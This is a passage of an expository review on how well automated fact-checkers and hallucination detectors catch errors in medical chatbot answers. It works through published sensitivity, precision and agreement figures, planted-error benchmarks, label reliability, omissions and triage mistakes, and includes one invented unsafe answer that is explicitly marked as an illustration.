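The system accepted 14,274 claims, so about 452 of them were probably wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 95 to 963. Masimov and colleagues don't compare this number with the 284 errors the checker caught, but together they give an estimate of its sensitivity:

284 ÷ (284 + 452) ≈ 39%

The checker's sensitivity would be about 23% if it accepted 963 wrong claims and about 75% if it accepted 95. The same numbers imply that 4.9% of the checked claims were wrong and that the checker left 97.7% of the correct ones unflagged. Even so, because errors were so rare, fewer than half of the claims it flagged were wrong. Claims it accepted still had a 3.2% chance of being wrong, compared with 4.9% for all checked claims.

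This estimate is rough because it depends on five wrong claims and one reviewer. Two of the five contained the same error, a threshold of 175 heartbeats per minute where the guideline has 170. The same claims also recur across settings and runs, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests. The checker had marked all 300 claims as supported, and any errors among the claims it had marked as impossible to settle would lower its sensitivity further.

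The other three missed errors were a blood pressure target that wrongly excluded 130, a Class IIa recommendation presented as Class I, and exercise advice that covered too many genetic heart diseases. The researchers believe that a program comparing numbers and the wording of recommendations would have caught four of the five.

### Adding a second checker

GPT-5.4 judged 906 of the verdicts again, using the same prompt and passages as GPT-4.1-mini. The 906 consisted of all 606 flags and the 300 accepted claims. The two models agreed on 74.2% of them. Two models that flagged claims at random, each as often as it did here, would have agreed on about 47.8%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap their actual agreement closed:

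κ = (0.742 − 0.478) ÷ (1 − 0.478) ≈ 0.51

This is conventionally considered moderate agreement. GPT-5.4 confirmed 82% of the real errors, but also 48% of the flags that the audit had classed as the checker's mistakes. Either the stronger model repeated many of the weaker model's false alarms, or the audit was wrong to class those flags as mistakes.

A service with two checkers could flag a claim only if both object, or if either one does. The published counts allow a rough comparison:

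| Rule | Flags | Real errors caught | Precision | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1-mini alone** | 606 | 284 | 47% | 39% |
| **Both models object** | 383 | 234 | 61% | 32% |
| **Either model objects** | about 1,130 | about 430 | 38% | 58% |

The last row is the least certain because it assumes that the 11 disputed claims represent all the accepted claims that GPT-5.4 would dispute. GPT-5.4 also wrote the answers, so it may have missed some of its own errors.

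### What the 1.7% error rate leaves out

After the check, GPT-5.4 rewrote the flagged claims. Of the 59 distinct errors, it fixed 38 (64%) and weakened 8 until they were easier to defend. Most of the rest stayed wrong or turned into different errors. The checker had also wrongly flagged 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guideline, and GPT-5.4 made 15 of them wrong when it rewrote them to address the checker's objections.

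The final answers still contained 76 flagged claims. The audit found that 49 were real errors, including 17 that the correction step had introduced, and 27 were false alarms. The 49 errors were in 32 of the 1,920 final answers, so Masimov and colleagues report that the system reduced the share of final answers with errors to 1.7%.

That rate counts only claims the checker was still flagging when the process stopped, so it leaves out wrong claims the checker had accepted. If the estimated 452 accepted errors were scattered at random over the 1,920 answers, about one answer in five would contain at least one (confidence interval 5% to 39%). Rewriting may have removed some of these errors or added others, but nothing directed it at claims the checker had accepted.

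The researchers also describe the reduction as "roughly an order of magnitude", but this compares 284 wrong claims before correction with 32 wrong answers after it. The number of wrong claims fell from 284 to 49, or about sixfold, again counting only errors that the checker could detect. If the wrong claims it accepted are included, and rewriting left them unchanged, the number would have fallen from about 736 to about 500, or by roughly a third.

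Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Model fees for the whole study came to $51.82, and checking and correcting an answer under one setting cost less than two cents. These figures exclude the time of the internist and the other auditors, who found that half the flags were wrong.

### Stronger checkers on other medical questions

GPT-4.1-mini is a small, cheap model, and a stronger checker might catch far more errors. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models on chatbot answers about mental health and pregnancy. The system split the answers into claims using MedScore, which the paper's first author also led. It then searched 30.3 million passages from research papers and textbooks instead of guidelines.

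The main test used 225 sentences that clinicians had originally marked as wrong. Five clinicians reviewed them again and kept only 86 as factual errors. The table shows how many of the 86 each model found, along with how often another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged its reasoning to be sound at every step:

| Checker | Sensitivity | Precision | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral Small 3** | 34.9% | 54.5% | 64% |
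| **GPT-5.4** | 25.6% | 56.4% | 89% |
| **Qwen3.6-27B** | 22.1% | 63.3% | 79% |
| **Mistral Small 4** | 19.8% | 58.6% | 75% |
| **MedGemma 27B** | 16.3% | 56.0% | 71% |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 8.1% | 53.8% | 67% |

GPT-5.4 reasoned best but caught only 22 of the 86 errors. When allowed to reason longer, it used eight times as many reasoning tokens but caught no more errors. Replacing the stored passages with Google searches lowered its sensitivity to between 15% and 17%. Mistral Small 3 found the most errors, but Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to lucky guesses, since it often overlooked or misread the evidence.

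Poor evidence seems to have been a major problem. Only 14.5% of the passages found by the best search method met all five of the researchers' criteria, such as whether a passage covered the right patients and confirmed or contradicted the claim. Even a model that reasons perfectly can miss an error if the passage doesn't address the claim. Cardiology guidelines full of thresholds are easier to check against than general advice about pregnancy or anxiety, which may explain why GPT-4.1-mini's estimated sensitivity was higher than GPT-5.4's here.

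The treatment of unsettled claims mattered more than the choice of model. When the researchers also counted claims with missing or conflicting evidence as flagged, GPT-5.4's sensitivity rose from 25.6% to 55.8%, while precision fell from 56.4% to 47.1%. The tradeoff looks attractive on this test, where 38% of the sentences were wrong, but precision would be much lower on ordinary answers, where errors are rarer.

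### How reliable are the human labels?

All these results depend on people recognizing errors, which they often fail to do. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers first looked for errors in each section of an answer. GPT-5 then did the same, and medical experts or professional fact-checkers ruled on the disputed sections. Based on those rulings, the first reviewers had found only about 20% of the errors, while GPT-5 had found 71% to 80%, with a precision of 90%.

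These scores overstate GPT-5's performance, because the experts mostly reviewed sections that GPT-5 or a first reviewer had flagged, and they saw the comments explaining each flag. Errors that everyone missed don't lower its scores. Even so, the study shows how much a checker's apparent precision depends on the labels. When Cecil and Freedman used only sections on which all the first reviewers agreed, GPT-5's precision was 2%, because those reviewers had unanimously marked just six sections as wrong.

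They also reexamined part of the dataset that Huang and colleagues had used. When GPT-5 flagged an error where the original clinicians had marked none, medical experts agreed with GPT-5 in 78% of cases. Some of these errors were trivial, such as the classification of a cheese, but one concerned how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test done during pregnancy. Huang and colleagues' clinicians had withdrawn 139 of the 225 original error labels. The dataset therefore seems to have contained false error labels and also missed some real errors.

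If the internist overlooked errors among the 100 accepted claims in the cardiology results, the checker's sensitivity was below 39%. The first reviewers' poor results don't apply directly to the internist, because judging one short claim about a threshold is easier than finding an error in a long answer. A second clinician's review of the same 100 claims would help show whether the internist missed any errors.

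*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) found that people also struggled to find errors in replies from mental health chatbots. Only 87 of 4,418 replies contained a hallucination that reviewers from different backgrounds had agreed on. Individual reviewers' F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity, averaged 0.54, even after the researchers excluded reviewers who scored below 0.2. A classifier trained on features such as contradictions and hedging scored 0.72 without consulting any guideline. Because errors were rare, the researchers balanced their samples. If the test samples were balanced too, flagging every reply would have scored 0.67, so the classifier's advantage over that approach may be small.

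Errors in the strength of advice can be especially easy to miss. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) asked GPT-4o what a woman who might be pregnant should do about isotretinoin, an acne drug that can severely harm a fetus. The answer advised stopping the drug after a positive test in one place and immediately in another. Pharmacists judged that she should stop immediately and that the answer understated the importance of folic acid. When GPT-4o checked its own answer, it identified 13 claims and labeled all of them true. A separate prompt asking for contradictions didn't reveal the conflicting advice about when to stop. Yet GPT-4o agreed with the pharmacists on all 20 short statements that the researchers had prepared, half of which were false.

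## How far can scores on planted errors be trusted?

Most tests of hallucination detectors use planted errors, like those in the 20 statements about isotretinoin. Researchers make a correct text false on purpose and count how often the detector flags it. These errors can be much easier to catch than a chatbot's own mistakes.

### Why researchers plant errors

Natural errors are slow to collect. Roughly 5% of the claims in the cardiology study were wrong, so a reviewer would have to read about 2,000 claims to find 100 errors, and would probably overlook some. Researchers who plant errors can have as many as they want and know where each one is. They can also compare two answers that differ only in the error, so length and style don't affect the result.

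*MedHal-Loc* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) planted one error in each of 300 medical statements to test whether detectors can locate it. One detector, which breaks a text into linked medical terms, had the second-best F1 score of the five tested at telling true answers from false ones. Yet the part of the statement it ranked as most suspicious contained the error only 39% of the time, compared with 36% for a random choice. A much simpler detector, which compared each clause with the evidence, found the error 62% of the time, compared with 42% for a random choice. A detector that can't locate a single clean error is unlikely to locate messier ones, so failing this test is much stronger evidence about a detector than passing it.

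Chen and colleagues also tried 40 false answers from an existing dataset, MedHallu. Three language models marked which words were wrong and mostly agreed with one another, but a human expert who checked 18 of the markings fully accepted only one. Most of the answers reversed a study's whole conclusion, so there was no particular phrase to mark. A language model had written these errors on instruction, although the researchers call them natural.

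### How MedHallu works

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MedHallu*, built a set of 10,000 questions about medical research, each with a correct answer and a false one. They created the false answers in four steps:

1. Qwen2.5-14B reads the question, the correct answer and the research text, and writes a false answer of about the same length.
2. GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B compare the two answers without the research text. The false answer passes if at least one of them picks it as the more accurate.
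3. Another model scores how strongly each answer entails the other. The lower of the two scores must be below 0.75, so that the false answer doesn't just reword the correct one.
4. If an answer fails, Qwen2.5-14B tries again with feedback. If no attempt passes, the researchers keep the one most similar to the correct answer and label it easy.

The other easy answers fooled one of the three models, medium answers fooled two, and hard answers fooled all three. "Hard" therefore means hard for three small models from 2024. Pandit and colleagues also tested one of those models, GPT-4o mini, as a detector. It scored low on hard answers partly because every hard answer had already fooled it.

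MedHallu is also an awkward test for a guideline checker. About 76% of its false answers are categorized as misunderstanding the question. In the category's example, the question is whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, and the answer says that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immunity. A guideline checker should accept that answer because it is true, but on MedHallu this would count as a missed hallucination. Many of the dataset's actual answers are more plainly false, judging by the reversed conclusions that Chen and colleagues found.

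### MedHallu scores in 2025 and 2026

Pandit and colleagues tested models that newer ones have since replaced. The table gives their F1 scores with and without the research text that contains the answer:

| Model | All answers, no text | Hard answers, no text | All answers, with text | Hard answers, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
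| **GPT-4o mini** | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| **Average of four medical models** | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

A detector that flagged every answer would score 0.67 on a balanced test. Without the research text, only GPT-4o beat that score overall, and it fell below it on hard answers. Providing the text helped more than switching to a better model. However, Pandit and colleagues supplied the right passage, whereas a guideline checker has to find it and often fails.

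Allowing the models to answer "not sure" raised GPT-4o's overall score without the text from 0.74 to 0.80, but it then gave a definite verdict on only 34% of the questions. In a clinic, someone else would have to check the other 66%.

Results from 2026 use different samples and measures, so they don't establish a single current best score. The detector in *CareGuardAI* (2026) scored an F1 of 0.79 on 200 MedHallu samples. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 models on a suite of medical tests that includes MedHallu. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first across the 19 tests that a program can score, with an average win rate of 66% against the other models, but that rate doesn't show how many hallucinations it catches.

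The highest score, an AUROC of 1 on MedHallu, means very little. One of the 22 detectors tested in *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), many of which read a model's internal states, reached it. The researchers themselves dismiss the result because their prompt contained both the correct and the false answer, so a detector could succeed by picking up differences in wording. A simple program that compared only the words of the answers reached 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.98 on HaluEval, a general set of planted errors. The MedHallu figures should be treated with some caution, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that GPT-4 wrote the false answers, while Pandit and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B.

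The detectors did much worse on errors that models made while writing freely. On RAGTruth, where human experts marked the errors, all 22 scored between 0.43 and 0.57, which is close to chance. On HaluBench, two classifiers trained on labeled examples reached about 0.91, but the methods that needed no labels stayed near chance. Neither dataset is mainly medical. A guideline checker depends less on style because it compares claims with evidence, but if it uses a language model as the judge, it could still catch oddly worded errors more easily.

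### A detector with seven sub-agents

Researchers can also provoke errors instead of writing them. In the 2025 red-teaming study *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, GPT-4o coordinated seven copies of o3, each of which looked for one kind of problem:

- false or outdated facts
- wrong or invented citations
- faulty reasoning
- neglect or distortion of the context the user gave
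- unsafe recommendations
- failure to follow instructions
- other inaccuracies.

The detector had an accuracy of 81.9%, a sensitivity of 83.2% and a precision of 79.8% on the study's balanced set of 260 items. These figures imply that it flagged roughly 20% of the good answers. If only one answer in ten were wrong, as might happen in ordinary use, about a third of the answers it flagged would be wrong.

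The wrong answers came from 131 prompts chosen to provoke hallucinations, while the good ones were near-ideal answers from HealthBench. The two groups therefore differed in more than accuracy, and a detector that responded to the difficulty of the question or the polish of the writing would also have scored well.

The researchers then used the detector to estimate how often 15 other models hallucinated on the 131 difficult prompts. They corrected for its mistakes with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

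estimated share wrong = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For example, if the detector flags 67% of answers, with a sensitivity of 83.2% and a specificity of 80%, the corrected rate is (0.67 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.832 + 0.80 − 1), or about 74%. Such a correction is probably why the study's headline rate of 74% is higher than its averages for both commercial models (62.6%) and open models (72.5%). The correction works only if the detector catches the 15 models' errors as well as it caught those in the test set.

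### Planting 13 kinds of error

In *When Rubrics Fail* (September 2026), researchers at the University of Oxford planted errors to test the grading method behind HealthBench. Doctors wrote a rubric for each HealthBench conversation, which is a list of things a good answer should or shouldn't do, and a language model awards points for each item. The researchers wanted to know whether the score falls when an answer contains a serious mistake. They used 13 types of error from the medical literature:

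- **Diagnosis:** a wrong diagnosis, or an additional one that nobody has tested for.
- **Treatment:** a wrong treatment, dose or threshold, or a drug that is unsafe for the patient.
- **Urgency:** sending a patient to the emergency department needlessly, or telling a patient who needs care to wait.
- **Evidence:** an invented study, too much confidence, or a conclusion applied to too many people.
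- **Gaps:** a missing step, or a failure to ask for necessary information.

OpenAI's o3 answered 500 HealthBench questions. For each answer, two models decided which kinds of error could apply. A dose error, for example, is possible only if the answer mentions a drug. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then inserted one error without changing the rest of the answer. A program checked the edits, and a language-model judge confirmed that the error was present, read naturally and could affect the patient's care. Answers that failed got one more attempt.

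Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 pairs of original and altered answers, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's management. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of the pairs. They disagreed mostly about invented evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and needless urgency, which can mislead a patient without changing the main treatment.

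The researchers measured the rubrics with a paired AUROC:

paired AUROC = share of pairs where the original scores higher + ½ × share of ties

On HealthBench, rubric scores distinguished original answers from altered ones with a result of 0.599, where 0.5 is chance. A rubric would get about the same result if it scored the original higher in 35% of pairs, the altered answer higher in 15%, and both equally in 50%. Ties were the most common outcome. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of 11, the result was close to chance. Replacing the grading model with Gemini 3.1 Pro or GLM 5.2 didn't change the overall pattern on HealthBench.

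The rubrics scored the original answer higher than the one with the planted error in most pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the hardest errors to detect, although the reviewers strongly agreed that they matter. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high left the score almost unchanged. A doctor who writes a rubric can't list every wrong number a chatbot might produce. A high HealthBench score therefore shows that an answer covers the expected points, but not that the rest of it is safe.

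Adding a criterion for each error type helped. The rubrics then caught 91% of the invented evidence and 62% of the wrong treatments in a subset of HealthBench, but the grader also often labeled real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

### Flags on the original answers

A checker that examines every claim can catch errors that nobody anticipated. The Oxford researchers tested a simplified version of SAFE, which searches for evidence on each claim, using 380 pairs of HealthBench answers that the rubric had scored equally. The checker isolated the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged 87.5% of those claims, so its sensitivity was about 78% (0.887 × 0.875).

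This is far higher than the 15% to 17% that GPT-5.4 with Google searches achieved on natural errors in answers about mental health and pregnancy. The topics and models differ, so planting may explain only part of the gap. It probably explains some of it, because a model that plants a wrong dose starts from the correct one, which other models have likely learned too. A chatbot's own error may instead come from a falsehood that the checker's model also learned.

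The same checker flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, which o3 had written and nobody had verified. Some of the flags were probably right, since o3 makes mistakes of its own. Others may have been raised on correct claims for which the search found no support. The share of answers with a false alarm could be anywhere from zero to 55.3%, and clinicians would have to review the flagged claims to determine it.

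The altered answers contained nearly all of the original text, so the checker would have flagged many of them even without the planted error. If its other flags were independent of the planted error, it would flag about 90% of altered answers (1 − 0.22 × 0.45) and 55% of originals. In practice, a user who saw only that an answer had a flag would learn much less than the 78% detection rate suggests.

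Planting errors reliably measures what share of them a detector catches, but it measures false alarms only if someone has checked the rest of the text for errors. MedHallu is better in this respect because its correct answers come from a research dataset, although experts labeled only 1,000 of its 10,000 questions.

### Tests on real questions

Some researchers use real conversations instead of planted errors. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested six language models on such conversations and found that, without special training or examples, the models were not reliable enough to serve as detectors.

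*PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on 282 real questions from a pancreatic cancer helpline. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with web search, checked each claim in a chatbot's answer, and a claim counted as wrong only if both rejected it. The researchers reviewed 100 answers by hand, half from GPT-5 and half from the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The automated check missed 3.2% of the answers with errors and wrongly flagged 5.8% of those without.

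These percentages fit one missed answer out of 31 and four false alarms out of 69. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as about 83%. The test was also easier than it looks, because the check only had to catch one error in an answer to succeed. If an answer contains four errors and a checker has a 50% chance of catching each, it will flag the answer 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), but a patient could still act on an error it missed.

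### Who decides what counts as an error?

With natural errors, the score depends on the people who label them. The first reviewers in the study by Cecil and Freedman missed most errors, and they also agreed little with one another. In the resulting dataset, MDHJudgments (September 2026), pairs of first reviewers gave the same label to a section of an answer 85% of the time. That sounds good until one considers that they marked only about 10% of sections as wrong. Two people who assigned labels at random, at that rate, would disagree only 18% of the time (2 × 0.10 × 0.90), and the reviewers disagreed 15.5% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale to kappa, compares the two:

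α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance) = 1 − (0.155 ÷ 0.182) ≈ 0.15

For ratings of whole answers, alpha was 0.16.

The medical experts and fact-checkers then reviewed 834 sections, most of them disputed. The experts confirmed errors in 530 of the 592 sections that GPT-5 had flagged and found errors in 173 of the 242 that it had not. GPT-5 therefore couldn't replace the first reviewers, who had caught many of the errors it missed.

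The later reviewers' judgments were also uncertain. Two medical experts judging the same section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. In 12% of their judgments, the medical experts said they needed to do more research. People seem to agree more when the question is narrower. In PanCanBench, two oncology fellows who graded answers against specific criteria had a kappa of 0.52, which is still only moderate agreement.

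Errors are even easier to miss when reviewers rate whole answers. In MDHJudgments, most of the longer answers that the first reviewers rated as fully accurate had an error in at least one section.

### How missing labels distort a detector's scores

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 claims are wrong. A detector flags 30 claims, of which 24 are wrong and 6 are correct. The first reviewers find only 10 of the 40 errors, mostly obvious ones, and the detector has flagged 8 of those 10. Its scores then depend on which errors the researchers know about:

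| Errors the researchers know about | Measured precision | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| **All 40** | 24 ÷ 30 = 80% | 24 ÷ 40 = 60% |
| **The 10 that the first reviewers found** | 8 ÷ 30 = 27% | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
| **Those 10 plus the detector's other 16 correct flags** | 24 ÷ 30 = 80% | 24 ÷ 26 = 92% |

With only the first reviewers' labels, the detector seems to raise many false alarms, because 16 of its correct flags are counted as wrong. Its sensitivity looks too high, because the calculation leaves out errors that both the reviewers and the detector missed. Having experts review the detector's flags corrects the precision but raises the measured sensitivity further, because every error this adds to the list is one the detector caught.

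MDHJudgments shows signs of both distortions. The first distortion helps explain why GPT-5's precision was only 2% on the first reviewers' labels. Cecil and Freedman also ran GPT-5 again and tried Gemini in its place, without sending the new flags to the reviewers. These runs had lower precision and sensitivity than the original run. Some of the new flags may have been real errors that nobody had labeled.

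To correct the sensitivity as well, reviewers would have to check a random sample of the unflagged claims, much as the internist did in the cardiology study. In the example, 16 of the 970 unflagged claims are wrong, so a random sample of 100 would contain only one or two errors. Researchers would need a much larger sample for a precise estimate, and the reviewers would have to recognize the errors in it.

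## Which dangerous answers can pass a guideline check?

Even a checker that made no mistakes and had a complete, current guideline would accept some dangerous answers. Suppose a man with high blood pressure tells a chatbot that he takes spironolactone. He believes this drug protects him from excess potassium, so he has switched to a potassium-based salt substitute. For a week his legs have felt weak and his heart has been skipping beats. His latest reading is 142/88, and he asks whether the salt substitute is a good idea. The chatbot gives this invented answer:

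> A reading of 142/88 counts as stage 2 high blood pressure. Eating less sodium can help lower it. The 2025 US guideline recommends potassium-based salt substitutes for many adults with high blood pressure. Ask your doctor to review your blood pressure at your next appointment.

The answer doesn't contradict the guideline. But spironolactone makes the body retain potassium, so the guideline's exception applies to this man. Weakness and an irregular heartbeat can be signs of a dangerously high potassium level, so they call for an urgent blood test. The answer leaves out the exception, treats a possible emergency as routine, and doesn't correct his false belief about the drug.

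### Advice that is missing

A checker tests only the claims in an answer, so it doesn't catch a missing warning. The chatbot's answer would still have passed if it had also left out the advice to see a doctor.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test that counts omissions as well as wrong advice. They adapted 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and added 1,000 variants with details changed. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three doctors rated each action from 1 (severe harm if done) to 9 (severe harm if left out). An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

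The latest version, from mid-2026, covers 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The share of cases with a potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems, and the four clinical tools had the lowest rates. An earlier version tested 31 models and found severely harmful recommendations in up to 22.2% of cases, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Because one case can contain several errors, the worst models made more than 40 severe errors per 100 cases, while the best made 12 to 15.

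Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so only those cases had a vital action to leave out. If omissions accounted for 80% of the worst model's cases with severe errors, it missed a vital action in about half of the cases that required one. The share of omissions may be somewhat inflated, because the automatic grader often counted advice as missing when an answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up.

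NOHARM's scoring shows why a claim check doesn't catch omissions. It gives mild, moderate and severe items weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a patient needs one action of each kind, and an answer includes only the mild and moderate ones. Everything it recommends is appropriate, so it scores 9 ÷ 9 = 100% for correctness, but it scores only 9 ÷ 33 = 27% for completeness. A claim check measures something like correctness, and nearly all the systems scored lower on completeness than on correctness.

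Having another model review the answer can restore some of the missing advice. Models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on NOHARM's combined measure when they reviewed another model's work instead of their own, though the gains depended on a strong model going last. Doctors are an imperfect safeguard. In a randomized trial of 101 doctors, access to GPT-5.4 improved their treatment plans, but they often left out appropriate recommendations it had given them.

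*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) instead sets out in advance what a sound diagnosis has to cover. The system uses 2,563 respiratory guidelines and reference documents to build a profile of each disease. Each profile lists the disease's typical features, the findings that count against it, the diseases it resembles, the essential tests, and the conditions for settling on the diagnosis. If a model's diagnosis is a possible blood clot in the lung, for example, it has to cover imaging and other causes of breathlessness.

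VeriDx marks each requirement as satisfied, unresolved or violated. If nobody has done a test, it treats the result as unresolved, not negative. The system then makes limited changes, such as adding a missing test or an overlooked disease, and removes a diagnosis only if there is explicit evidence against it.

Cao and Chen tested this on 188 real lung cases, revealing the information in three stages. A language model graded the results, with 1 as the top score:

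| Model | Choosing tests | Revising the diagnosis | Final diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 0.24 → 0.64 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.61 → 0.66 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.32 → 0.65 | 0.35 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.71 | 0.62 → 0.66 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 0.28 → 0.60 | 0.33 → 0.66 | 0.60 → 0.70 | 0.63 → 0.66 |

The profiles account for most of the improvement. Without them, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.33 for choosing tests and 0.36 for revising the diagnosis. The gains in treatment were much smaller, and treatment is what many patients ask chatbots about. VeriDx also uses a disease's profile only when a model lists that disease as a possible diagnosis. If the model leaves out a clot, VeriDx can catch the omission only if the profile of a disease the model did list includes a clot as an alternative. So far, VeriDx has no profiles outside respiratory medicine.

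### Correct advice for the wrong patient

Guidelines describe groups of patients, so a checker needs facts about the individual patient to identify which recommendations apply. Penicillin may be the right drug for an infection and still kill someone who is allergic to it. Isotretinoin may be right for severe acne, but not during pregnancy. Poor kidney function can turn a standard dose into an overdose. Some drugs, such as spironolactone and extra potassium, are safe alone but dangerous together.

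*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks statements against the patient's own medical record. The system splits a text into claims and the record into facts, then retrieves the facts most relevant to each claim. Llama 3.1 70B classifies each claim as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record. In one example, a summary contained a mistake that no guideline could have revealed. It stated that a patient had needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but the record showed that doctors had inserted it for a procedure.

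Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements from hospital summaries about 100 patients, with three clinicians labeling each statement. VeriFact agreed with the final labels up to 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. They therefore suggest that VeriFact does better than the average clinician at this task.

The comparison is unfair to the clinicians, because the final labels came from majority votes and further review, which remove many individual mistakes. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each clinician independently picks the right one with probability p. Two clinicians then agree with probability

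p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 88.5% when p is about 94%. By this rough estimate, a typical clinician would match the correct label about as often as VeriFact did.

Agreement was much lower, at 34%, on claims from AI-written summaries that at least one clinician had marked as unsupported. If the clinicians had split two to one on every claim, the figure would be about the same, since only one of the three possible pairs of clinicians would agree. Most statements were supported, so VeriFact's high overall score is weak evidence of how well it detects errors.

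A record check and a guideline check find different errors, but even together they could miss the danger in the invented answer. The guideline supports the sentence about salt substitutes, and the answer makes no claim about the man's drugs for VeriFact to test. To catch the danger, the system would have to look up each of the guideline's exceptions in the man's record. There it would find spironolactone, which means the recommendation doesn't apply to him.

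If the record doesn't mention an exception, the system should ask the patient instead of assuming that the advice is safe, because records are often incomplete. For instance, those in the VeriFact test lacked notes from outpatient clinics and many hospital wards.

### Wrong urgency and unasked questions

An answer can describe a patient's condition accurately and still recommend the wrong level of care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's consumer health tool soon after its January 2026 launch. They wrote 60 patient descriptions and varied details such as race and sex to get 960 responses. In each response, the tool had to choose between care at home, a doctor's visit within weeks, a visit within 24 to 48 hours, and the emergency department.

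The tool recommended a visit within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), but this widely reported figure comes from only two scenarios. The tool underestimated the urgency in 28 of 32 responses about a severe asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. It made no such errors in 128 responses about strokes and other textbook emergencies.

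A claim check can miss a wrong conclusion drawn from accurate observations. In the asthma case, the tool correctly reported that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of poor breathing, and that he could still speak in full sentences, but it drew the wrong conclusion from these observations.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the test prompt required a single-letter answer and banned clarifying questions. Real chatbots have neither restriction. But chatbots rarely ask for the information they need even when researchers let them answer freely.

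*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models descriptions of symptoms that became more detailed over one to three messages. GPT-5.5 classified the main action in each answer. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 19.0% of answers did so. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent visit to a doctor too early.

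The table shows how five of the models handled urgency, without and with the instruction:

| Model | Urgent cases missed | Other cases sent to urgent care |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 15.7% → 9.8% | 18.3% → 16.5% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 19.6% → 13.7% | 10.1% → 8.3% |
| **Gemini Flash Lite** | 5.9% → 19.6% | 20.2% → 6.4% |
| **Gemini Pro** | 45.1% → 37.3% | 2.8% → 6.0% |
| **HuatuoGPT-o1** | 86.3% → 56.9% | 1.8% → 0.5% |

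The instruction made Gemini Flash Lite raise fewer false alarms but miss more than three times as many urgent cases. The test had only 51 urgent situations, so the exact percentages are uncertain. It also cut answers off at 300 tokens, which may have hidden advice that came later. But late advice is itself a problem. When Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT-5.5 only "I feel dizzy", it gave first aid tips and a long list of emergency signs, and put its questions at the end.

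Other studies from 2026 found fewer missed emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%). In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked chatbots 150 questions about breathing and lung problems (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). ChatGPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers to 88% of them. However, it underestimated the urgency of 8% of the 50 high-risk questions, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1.

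In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of care 89% of the time and generally recognized emergencies. But half of the cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%. Differences in results between studies probably depend as much on the choice of cases as on the models.

A checker could treat the level of care as a separate claim. "Ask your doctor at your next appointment" implies that the man's symptoms can wait. If the checker made that claim explicit and compared it with guidance on high potassium, it could flag the claim. It would need to read the patient's message as well as the answer.

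### False beliefs in the question

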